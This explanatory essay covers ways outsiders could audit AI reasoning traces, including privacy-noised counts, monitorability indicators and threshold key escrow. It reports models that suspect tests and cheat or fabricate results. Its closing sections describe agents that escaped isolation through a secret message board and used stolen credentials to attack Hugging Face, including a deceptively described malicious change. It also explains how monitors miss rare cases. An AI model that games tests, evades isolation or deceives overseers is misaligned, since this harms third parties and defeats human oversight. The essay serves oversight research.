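Suppose a provider counts the customers for whom a model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Each customer counts at most once, so adding or removing one changes the total by no more than 1. The provider then adds to the total a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. This noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1.

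If the true total is 500, the published figure will be within 3 of it 95% of the time. An error of less than 1% won't matter to anyone using the statistic. But if an auditor wants to know whether the true total is one or zero, and both are equally likely beforehand, the auditor will guess correctly about 70% of the time with the best possible rule, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

Noise is less of an obstacle when an auditor is looking for several cases rather than one. If an auditor raised an alarm whenever the published figure was above 4, the alarm would go off less than 1% of the time with no real cases and about 97.5% of the time with seven. Detecting a single incident is mathematically the same problem as detecting a single customer, so noise that stops a snoop from finding one customer also stops an auditor from finding one incident.

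Repeated publication worsens the trade-off because the values of ε add up. If a provider published a new count every week with ε set to 1, the total for a customer who appeared every week would reach 52 after a year, which is almost no privacy guarantee. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would require a weekly ε of 1/52, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise to about 74. An auditor tracking 20 properties of the traces would have to divide the weekly ε among them.

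### Urania and provably private insights

Google researchers extended the differential privacy guarantee to written summaries. Knop and Liu (2025) describe the method in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, and *Urania* (2025) gives the full details. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a later system of the same kind, describes the method as a differentially private version of Clio.

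As in Clio, a model first extracts the user's intention and some keywords from each conversation. Urania then groups the conversations with an algorithm that adds noise, counts the keywords in each group and adds noise to those counts. A model writes each group's summary from the most frequent keywords. The guarantee covers these summaries because processing a differentially private result can't make it less private unless the processing uses the original data again.

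*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that evaluators in Google's tests preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones, even though writing from keywords instead of real conversations might make them vaguer. An attack designed to detect whether a given conversation was in the data was also less successful against Urania than against the alternatives. Google has since applied Urania to conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images, but it analyzed the users' requests, not the model's reasoning.

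Differential privacy doesn't stop the people running the system from reading the data. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes running the analysis in secure enclaves to prevent this. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical design, which collects statistics from many users' devices.

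In the system described in Google's slides, published by USENIX, an analyst can write any question as a prompt. A model in the enclave answers it for each transcript, and the analyst receives only a table of noisy counts. An auditor could ask whether a reasoning trace mentions switching off a monitor. The slides' own example sorts transcripts of everyday speech, with labels such as "reminder" and "business meeting".

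### Why rare events disappear

The same slides include a third label, "alien encounter", which the system doesn't release. An unusual label can by itself reveal that a particular person is in the data, so the system publishes a discovered label only if enough people's transcripts received it.

The cutoff is usually higher than people expect. Suppose ε is 1 and the provider wants at most a one-in-a-million chance of publishing a label that applies to only one customer. The noisy count then has to exceed about 14:

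| Customers with the label | Chance of publishing it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 5 | about 1 in 18,000 |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 14 | 44% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

If a model tried to copy itself to an outside server in five customers' sessions, the auditor would almost certainly never see the label.

Clio's minimum group size can similarly remove rare misbehaviour from the results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports one of the few published rates for serious misbehaviour. In 0.251% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service or inventing research results. At that rate, 100,000 tasks would contain about 251 cases. If those cases were split evenly among ten kinds of misbehaviour, each group would have about 25, and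 a minimum group size of 50 would remove them all.

Clio groups conversations by topic, so traces that describe inventing a test result might not form a group of their own. They could end up among thousands of ordinary traces about debugging, and a summary of that group would mention debugging but could omit the invented results.

Naming the category in advance solves part of the problem. If the auditor and the provider agree to count attempts to disable a monitor, for example, the label reveals nothing about any customer, and the provider can publish the noisy count even when it is low. The provider can also run a safety classifier on every trace and show the flagged share of each group, much as Clio's analysts can colour groups by classifier score. Both methods lose the main advantage of a system like Clio because they find only what somebody thought to look for.

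More data also helps. In ten million traces, the rate reported for GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 25,000 cases, so noise of a few units wouldn't matter. The obstacle is therefore a small number of cases rather than a low rate in itself, and for the most dangerous behaviour even one case may be important.

Limiting each customer to one record can also hide a large incident. If an agent working for one company writes 500 alarming traces overnight, the published total rises by only 1. Counting all 500 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 707, enough to hide a customer with that many traces. Aggregates are much better at detecting a habit that a model shows with many customers, so auditors need another way to learn of an incident confined to one.

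### Secrets that appear in every trace

Differential privacy protects individuals, so it doesn't protect a secret that all the traces share. Suppose a provider has taught its model an unusual method for checking proofs, and the model names the method in every trace. Removing one customer's data barely changes how often the name appears, so Urania's keyword counts could reveal the name even though the privacy guarantee holds.

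The provider would have to remove such terms itself, and an auditor could not easily tell whether it had also removed something embarrassing. Agreeing and committing to a list of forbidden words before the analysis would at least prevent the provider from adding words after seeing the results. Counts can also reveal commercial information. Tamkin and colleagues mention that providers hesitate to release usage data because competitors can use it to learn about the providers' customers.

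### How often models write that they suspect a test

OpenAI has published percentages about the content of reasoning traces. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study, dated 3 November 2026, in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured how often six models wrote that they might be in a test. Depending on the model, this happened in 57.0% to 83.7% of attempts at a safety test called "Respect warnings" and in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable episodes from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

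All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. The reason seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Success fell to 22.8% when the model thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, which would give it a reason to ignore any warning it mistook for one.

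The overall rate of suspicion couldn't have revealed this. The researchers had to divide the attempts by guessed purpose, a breakdown that an outside auditor would have had to request in advance. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests with real episodes only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

Exame (2026) points out that the figures count suspicions of being tested that are written in the text, and don't prove that a model deliberately hid anything. A falling rate would also be hard to interpret, because the model might suspect tests less often or might have stopped writing its suspicions down.

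Reported rates also depend on definitions. OpenAI studies "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the task. Two providers could report very different rates for similar models because only one used the broader category. OpenAI also warns that metagaming may not stay readable in traces as training continues.

A classifier's mistakes distort low rates proportionally more than high ones. Suppose it misses 10% of the traces that express suspicion and wrongly flags 2% of the others. A reported rate of 4.6% would then mean a true rate of about 3.0%, and about 42% of the flagged traces would be false positives. At a reported 83.7%, the true rate would be about 93%. The misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol's coding tasks is so rare that one false alarm per thousand tasks would account for roughly 40% of the reported cases.

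OpenAI has tried to get more representative figures before release by simulating deployment. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model respond instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations. But according to Infobae, OpenAI has since warned that models can notice inconsistencies in simulated tool results, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next.

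### Perplexity as an indirect measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) gave figures for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. These figures concern traces only indirectly. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

The published values are logarithms. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1.

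The link to reasoning comes from an OpenAI study published twelve days earlier. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing any reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their traces. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

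draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task its models can do without written reasoning. That would be more informative for an auditor than perplexity alone. Perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes OpenAI's own caveat that written reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Developers also use different training data and divide text into tokens differently, so their figures are hard to compare, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects.

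### The indicators proposed at ICML

Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest proposed more direct statistics at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to publish four indicators and to give qualified outsiders access to traces. In a November revision, Davies and Bearman (2026) count access as a separate indicator and add details of the model's architecture, since a new design could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

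The indicators follow a chain of conditions. A trace has to exist, people have to be able to read it, it has to reflect the real computation, a monitor has to catch harm with its help, and it has to reveal more than the model's actions do. Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. All three received the same marks:

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Disclosure by all three |
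|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average readability on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests for different kinds of misleading reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Partial |
| Uplift | Monitor's performance with actions only, traces only, and both | Full |

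Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set of indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each one. By their own marks, though, developers have reported four of the indicators only partially. They say that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

Faithfulness needs several tests because a trace can be misleading in different ways. Researchers can add a hint to a question and check whether the trace mentions using it, which catches reasoning invented to justify an answer. They can alter or remove part of the trace and see whether the answer changes. They can also reword the trace while keeping its meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording probably carried information that a reader couldn't see.

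Uplift is closest to what an auditor would want to know before demanding access. If a monitor that sees only actions catches 60% of harmful behaviour, and one that also sees traces catches 80%, the uplift is 20 percentage points. It can be negative, as it was in a British test of GPT-6 Astra. It can also shrink, either because the traces have become less informative or because monitors have become better at judging actions.

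A detection rate can overstate how much harmful behaviour a monitor catches if the monitor doesn't cover all of the model's work. A monitor that covers only half of the traffic and detects 90% of the harmful behaviour in it detects about 45% overall. Davies and Bearman leave coverage out of their framework, though they note that outside testers have found gaps in coverage.

They also deliberately leave the choice of tests to developers, who can then adopt better methods as they appear and have no fixed test to train towards. But a developer can also choose the test that gives the best result, and nobody can compare its score with a competitor's. To allow comparisons, at least some of the tests would have to be standard, perhaps with fresh questions that an outside body kept secret until each test.

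The choice of indicators also depended on judgement. Davies and his co-author scored 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on five criteria and consulted about ten researchers, but no independent raters repeated the scoring.

### Who can check the figures

A developer's figures about hidden traces are hard to reproduce without them, so Davies and Bearman treat access to the traces as a condition for verifying the other indicators. They cite a pilot in which several developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raw traces from internal models under agreed terms. Google DeepMind says it may give outsiders raw traces if that is proportionate to a specific purpose. Outsiders can do some testing on their own, and Davies and Bearman cite a study by Mayne and colleagues that examined faithfulness in 18 leading models.

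An auditor who isn't allowed to read the traces could still check a reported rate by having an enclave run the agreed classifier on a random sample from the provider's log. If the provider reported a rate of 4.6%, a sample of 1,000 traces would normally confirm it to within 1.3 percentage points. A rate of 0.251% would need a much larger sample, because 1,000 traces would contain no cases about 8% of the time. Estimating that rate to within a quarter of its value would take about 25,000 traces.

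A provider that generates its own privacy noise can cheat by redrawing it until the published count looks good, then blaming any discrepancy on differential privacy. The enclave should therefore generate the noise, and the parties should allow only one run for each count.

OpenAI's perplexity figures would need a different check, because the company measured them on a held-out part of its own code. Outsiders would need both the models and that code to repeat the measurement. If OpenAI committed to the test data in advance, it couldn't switch to easier data later, but an auditor would also need evidence that the models hadn't been trained on any of the test data.

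Running the same classifier again also repeats its mistakes. To measure its error rates, somebody has to read and hand-label a sample of traces. The provider could supply traces from tests, which contain no customer data, but these would probably be a poor substitute. In OpenAI's figures, its models wrote about being tested several times as often in the safety test as in real use, so a classifier's error rates might be quite different on test traces than on customers' traces.

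## Sealed traces opened on a trigger: threshold escrow

An incident that involves only one customer tends not to show up in published counts. To find out what happened, somebody has to read that customer's traces. Under escrow, each trace would stay encrypted until agreed conditions were met, and several parties would have to act together to open it.

### Splitting a key into five shares

The basic tool is *secret sharing*. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a version based on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola.

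Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 2 and 3, and uses them to write a formula:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x² (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means dividing by 11 and keeping the remainder. The secret is the value at x = 0, and each holder gets the value at another point:

| Holder | x | 7 + 2x + 3x² | Share |
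|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Regulator | 2 | 23 | 1 |
| Auditor | 3 | 40 | 7 |
| Court | 4 | 63 | 8 |
| User representative | 5 | 92 | 4 |

Suppose the provider refuses to cooperate, but the regulator, the auditor and the court agree to open a trace. They multiply their shares by fixed weights that depend only on the three positions. The regulator's weight is 3/(3 − 2) × 4/(4 − 2) = 6. The same method gives 3 for the court and −8 for the auditor, which is also 3 modulo 11. They then add the results:

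6×1 + 3×7 + 3×8 = 51, which leaves a remainder of 7.

If the court refuses too, the regulator and the auditor can't recover the secret. For a missing share y, the secret would be 27 + 3y modulo 11. As y runs from 0 to 10, this takes each of the eleven possible values exactly once, so they learn nothing about the secret from their two shares, however much computing power they have.

A real scheme would use a far larger modulus and split a 256-bit key into shares. The provider would encrypt the trace with that key, so the size of the shares wouldn't depend on the length of the trace.

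### Opening one trace at a time

In *threshold decryption*, the holders permanently share one private key and use their shares to open one sealed trace at a time, without ever putting the key together. Putting it together to open one trace would expose them all. A separate shared key for each trace would also avoid that risk, but a provider with ten million traces a month would have to send every holder ten million shares.

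The same five shares can illustrate a standard method called ElGamal encryption. This time the arithmetic is modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat after eleven steps:

1. The public key is 2^7 = 128, which leaves 13.
2. To seal a trace, the provider picks a random number, say 5. It stores 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9, alongside the trace. It locks the trace with 13^5, which leaves 4, and then deletes both the 5 and the 4.
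3. Each cooperating holder raises the stored 9 to the power of their share. The regulator gets 9^1 = 9, the auditor gets 9^7, which leaves 4, and the court gets 9^8, which leaves 13.
4. They combine these results using the earlier weights as powers. 9^6 × 4^3 × 13^3 leaves 4, which unlocks the trace.

Nobody has learned the 7 or anyone else's share, and opening the next trace will require three new results. Anyone could find the 7 by trial and error because the numbers here are so small, but that is computationally infeasible with numbers of realistic size. The holders can also generate the private key jointly, so nobody ever has all of it.

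### Who holds the shares

If opening a trace takes three of the five holders, no two can open it alone, and it can still be opened if two refuse or lose their shares. The provider therefore can't block an opening by itself. But if the provider pays the auditor and can influence its decisions, it needs to persuade only one more holder. Requiring four holders would make collusion harder, as with the witnesses of a log, but any two could then block an investigation.

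*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019), a proposal for unlocking encrypted phones, divides control more widely. Custodians such as courts, government agencies, civil rights groups and universities run the system. The police need the custodians' approval to identify a set of randomly chosen device owners, called delegates, and must then find them in person. The proposal requires this effort because it makes mass surveillance impractical.

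The shares control access only to the sealed copy. If the provider keeps a readable copy for its own monitoring, it can read the trace at any time, and the escrow's main benefit is that others can read it without the provider's consent. If the provider deletes the readable copy after the request finishes, the escrow also restricts the provider's own access. Either way, the provider does the sealing, so the holders also need evidence that the sealed trace is the original, such as a commitment logged at the time.

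### A trigger that a machine can check

The parties also have to agree on what justifies opening a trace. Apple designed a trigger that software could check when it announced a system in August 2021 for finding known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Apple (2021) set out the design in a security review, and the cryptographer Benny Pinkas, in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, described its two layers of encryption. It would have worked like this:

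1. The user's device computes a fingerprint of each photo before uploading it to iCloud. Unlike an ordinary hash, this fingerprint is meant to stay the same if someone resizes or crops the picture.
2. The device compares the fingerprint with an encrypted database of known abuse images, using a method that hides the result from the device.
3. The device uploads the photo with a *safety voucher*. The voucher's inner layer contains a low-resolution copy of the photo. Apple's server can remove the outer layer only if the photo matched.
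4. Under each outer layer is one share of the key to all of that account's inner layers. With too few matches, Apple has too few shares to recover the key.
5. The device also sends some fake matches, so that Apple can't count the real ones below the threshold.
6. Above the threshold, Apple can open the inner layers of the matching photos and no others. Staff look at the low-resolution copies before disabling the account and reporting it to a child safety organisation.

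The mathematics is the same as for the five holders, except that the shares come from matching photos instead of people.

Apple expected to set the threshold at 30 matches. In a test on 100 million harmless photographs, it found three false matches. To choose the threshold, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million and aimed for less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging any given account. If errors are independent, 30 matches is a cautious choice. An account with five million photos would have five false matches on average, and its chance of reaching 30 would be about 3 in 100 trillion. This calculation wouldn't cover someone who deliberately made harmless pictures that matched the database.

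### Why Apple withdrew the design

Critics worried more about who would control the database than about false matches. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports concerns from security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that governments could use the system for mass surveillance. A government that got a picture of a protest banner into the database could look for people who had saved it.

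Apple couldn't inspect the abuse images itself, because US law restricts who may possess them, so its review had assumed that other pictures might get into the database. Apple therefore planned to use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child safety organisations under different governments. Every device would get the same database, and Apple would publish a hash of it so that users and auditors could detect a substitution. Human reviewers would be a further check.

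These safeguards would have made secret misuse difficult, but Apple would still have controlled the scanning policy. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, pointed out that nothing technical prevented Apple from scanning photos that never left the device. Apple had chosen to scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud, and a government could press it to change that policy.

According to the EFF, more than 60,000 people signed a petition against the plan. Apple postponed it in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) reports that Apple gave its reasons only the following year, in reply to a child safety group. Those reasons were close to the critics' objections. IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) summarises a warning from Apple's director of user privacy that the system could give data thieves new ways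 in, lead to bulk surveillance and create demand for searches of other encrypted messages.

Operators of a similar trigger for reasoning traces would face the same pressure to widen the search, and the trigger would be less accurate. Apple's system detected copies of known pictures, whereas a classifier has to detect descriptions of deception in new text. Its errors would also cluster around certain kinds of use. A security company whose agents discuss monitoring tools all day might pass a threshold of 30 in one morning. The same threshold would miss a model that tried to copy itself to an outside server once, because its count would be far too low.

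Lowering the threshold to one would catch the single attempt, but the holders would also have to open the trace for every false alarm. If there were 1,000 false alarms a month and three holders each spent half an hour on every one, the reviews would take 1,500 hours a month, the work of more than nine full-time staff.

Automatic triggers make more sense for events that software can recognise exactly. A provider might plant a fake password that no legitimate task requires, and seal each trace so that it opens if the agent uses that password. Somebody would still have to check that the trigger works. In Apple's design, outside researchers could inspect the code on their own devices, but a provider would run everything on its own servers and could produce vouchers that never opened. An auditor would therefore want the vouchers to come from an attested enclave.

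### A trigger that an institution has to judge

In aviation, institutions decide when to open recordings and how much to reveal. An airliner's cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' conversation, and the airline can't normally edit the recording. Investigators have reason to listen after an accident or serious incident. Rules set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, restrict the recordings to accident investigation. A country can make an exception only if its designated authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely harm to investigations.

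US law limits disclosure in stages. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't release the recording to the public. It publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. Someone suing the airline can get more only if a judge reviews the material privately and decides a fair trial requires it. The judge must then order that the material be used only in that case. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses pilots, doesn't use the recordings to fine them or take away their licences.

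These limits exist partly because pilots might speak less freely if anything they said could be published or used to punish them. Training a model on what investigators found could likewise make its later traces less revealing, so an escrow agreement could forbid the developer from training on opened traces.

Staged disclosure would also suit traces. The holders might let a small investigating team read one customer's traces from the hour before an incident. The team would publish only the lines that explained what the agent did, with names and passwords removed. Anyone who needed to see more would need a judge's approval.

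A recording also has to survive until someone asks for it. Many cockpit recorders keep only the last two hours, though newer rules require 25 hours. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, nobody switched off the recorder in time, and it recorded over the sound of the accident. An escrow would need to keep traces for longer than incidents normally take to be discovered, which could be months if an agent had planted a hidden fault in a program.

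Some emergencies don't leave time for a careful decision. *Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network that can reveal selected users, lists requirements for acceptable police access. They include quick access when danger is imminent, the ability to refuse a request on ethical grounds, and a way to revoke the privileges of an agency that abuses them, with the revocation visible to users. A trace escrow could let holders approve urgent requests within hours and require a full review afterwards.

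### Recording secret access: surveillance orders

Three colluding holders could open a trace without anyone else finding out. US courts have a related problem with electronic surveillance. A judge can order a technology company to hand over a customer's data and seal the order, which keeps it secret while the investigation continues. Judges often forget to unseal these orders, so the public never learns about them. In 2016, a prosecutor in Brooklyn was arrested for forging judges' signatures to spy on a love interest.

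Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system that leaves public evidence of each order without revealing its contents:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order on a public append-only log, along with the date when the seal expires.
2. The investigating agency posts a commitment to its request for data and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order, for example that both name the same email address.
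3. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplied, with a proof that the data is what the order covered.
4. After the expiry date, anyone can ask for the order and check it against the commitment.

A forged order would fail at the second step, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment. If identifying the order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that its request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders. Each proof is 287 bytes. Generating one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking it took at most about a third of a second.

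The courts can also publish totals without any judge disclosing their own figures. A judge who has issued 40 orders, for example, sends random numbers to eleven of the twelve regional appeals courts and sends the twelfth whatever number brings the total to 40. Each appeals court adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and adding the twelve sums gives the national total. Each judge's figure stays secret unless all twelve courts collude. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds.

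The holders of a trace escrow could use the same methods. They would log a cryptographic commitment to each request to open a trace, its grounds and a date by which the affected customer would be told. Regulators in several countries could publish the total number of openings without revealing which provider each one concerned.

But the mathematics doesn't force people to log what they do. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that an agency and a company acting together could post nothing. Their design relies on judges to check the log when the data is used as evidence in court. Similarly, a regulator could refuse to consider any trace opened without a public record, although this wouldn't deter holders who only wanted to read the trace.

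### Making the record a condition of access

In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), Matthew Green (who later examined providers' encrypted reasoning blocks), Kaptchuk and Van Laer tried to close this gap for encrypted messages. In their design, a warrant works only after a judge has approved it and the police have published some agreed information about it, along with a proof that it follows a public policy, such as a limit on the number of people under surveillance. Kaptchuk explains in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the mathematics should make the master key unusable without this public record.

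Whether this is possible depends on when the warrant takes effect. If the police publish it before a message is sent, the method uses known cryptography. The sender's software downloads from the log the latest police entry, which contains the encrypted warrant. It attaches a second encrypted copy of the message, which the police can open only if the warrant covers that message.

Messages sent before the warrant are much harder to handle. The sender would have to lock each one so that a proof of some future log entry would open it. The only known general tool for this is extractable witness encryption, which probably can't exist for every kind of statement. Matthew Green and colleagues proved that any system meeting their definition for past messages would itself provide a form of this encryption. They suggest that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse. They stress that they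 were investigating what is possible, not proposing a system for real use.

This is a drawback for a trace escrow, because investigators usually want traces written before anyone knew of a problem. The method for future messages would still help a regulator who wanted to watch one high-risk agent from an announced date. For older traces, the five holders could agree to act only after a request appeared in the log, but three dishonest holders could break that agreement without leaving any evidence.

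### "Keys Under Doormats"

The best-known case against escrow comes from 15 computer scientists and security experts. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, responded to demands from US and British leaders for access to encrypted communications. Many of them had opposed a similar American plan in the 1990s, the Clipper Chip, which the government eventually dropped. They raised four main objections:

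- *Old keys.* Secure services increasingly delete each key after use, so that a thief can't read old messages. Escrow requires someone to keep a way of opening them.
- *Complexity.* Every new feature can create flaws, and access features are hard to test because the police use them secretly.
- *Concentrated targets.* Anyone who steals the escrow keys can read everything they protect.
- *Jurisdiction.* If one government gets access, others will demand it too, including governments with little respect for the rule of law.

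Such systems have been misused before. In 2004 and 2005, someone used interception features in Vodafone Greece's network to tap the phones of about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months.

The paper was mainly concerned with messages that the service carrying them couldn't read. An AI provider's servers, however, generate reasoning traces in readable form, so escrowing a trace doesn't break a promise that only the user can read it. The complexity would also be more manageable, because escrow would involve a few large providers instead of hundreds of thousands of developers.

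Speed is another difference. Abelson and colleagues said that engineers would normally split such valuable keys among several holders or keep them offline, but that police demands for rapid access made this impractical. An incident investigation can usually wait a day or two for three holders to respond. They also noted that many companies already escrow the keys to their own laptops, and that this works tolerably well within one company or a well-regulated industry in a single jurisdiction.

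The objection about old keys still applies to customers with zero data retention, because escrow would create a lasting copy of traces that otherwise wouldn't be kept. It would be reasonable to exempt these customers or let them hold the sealed copy themselves. The provider may already store other customers' traces, but escrow would give thieves more places to attack. The paper also warns about systems that give outsiders direct access to readable data, and mentions that Chinese agents had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets.

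Jurisdiction may be the hardest problem. A provider with customers in a hundred countries can't give each government a share. If only American institutions hold shares, a European customer has little reason to trust them. If a second government insists on its own escrow, a trace will be only as private as the weaker of the two escrows.

### Courts can order disclosure anyway

Whatever the escrow agreement says, a court can order the provider to hand over any readable copy it has. The *New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked for records of ChatGPT conversations to find out how it used their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its chat logs. OpenAI had argued that preserving them conflicted with its data retention policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million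 ChatGPT Logs*.

Wang then ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered instead to search them itself and hand over only those involving the news organisations' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected the offer and that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

The National Law Review lists three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient to protect users' privacy. She had reduced the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the parties could do with the material. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs.

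According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the 20 million conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude those of business and API customers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, near the end of that period, so only a few of the conversations can have hidden reasoning traces. But a court that considers ordinary conversations relevant enough to disclose could decide the same about traces.

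An escrow would make more difference if the provider had no readable copy. The court would then have to order three of the holders to cooperate, and each could argue for limits on what to open. A preservation order could also stop the holders from destroying old traces on schedule. The escrow agreement should therefore disclose to customers that a court may override its deletion dates and its conditions for opening.

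### Proposals for AI reasoning

No provider is known to have put its models' reasoning traces in escrow, and there doesn't seem to be a detailed proposal from 2025 or 2026 for opening them with a shared key after an agreed trigger. The closest design is TRUST, but its auditors read the segments of every submitted trace instead of waiting for a trigger.

TRUST keeps the text on IPFS, a file-sharing network in which many computers can hold copies of the same file. If someone copied an encrypted trace from such a network and the key leaked years later, deleting the original would not protect the copy. An escrow should therefore restrict access to the encrypted traces as well as the keys.

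For now, outsiders read traces only when a provider agrees or a court orders it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, OpenAI chose to let outside assessors read the agents' traces on its premises.

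## Outside assessors reading traces inside OpenAI

Outsiders can read traces under supervision without any new cryptography. While OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking tasks, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, then spent six days in OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

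### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days at the end of July and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The researchers pointed out gaps in the material, and OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit, in mid-August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the secret message board. The two sets overlapped, and in total the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

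To test whether their set of transcripts was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 supports a figure above 95% with the usual statistical confidence only if at most one message has no matching transcript. The comparison is useful because the board and the transcripts are separate records, although OpenAI supplied both. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted them, and the researchers saw no sign that it had.

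The assessors interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't search the company's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. METR had wanted more access. In July, it asked that outside investigators be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

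Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read a two-million-token transcript. So the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers checked what they could by hand.

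About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that same model. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they say they might have missed it. Its main fault was believing what it read. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calls it "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. According to a second analysis, the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

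### What the reasoning explained

The agents' actions looked like an attempt to steal test answers, and The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's first account describes the attack that way. But the agents' reasoning and messages suggested that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

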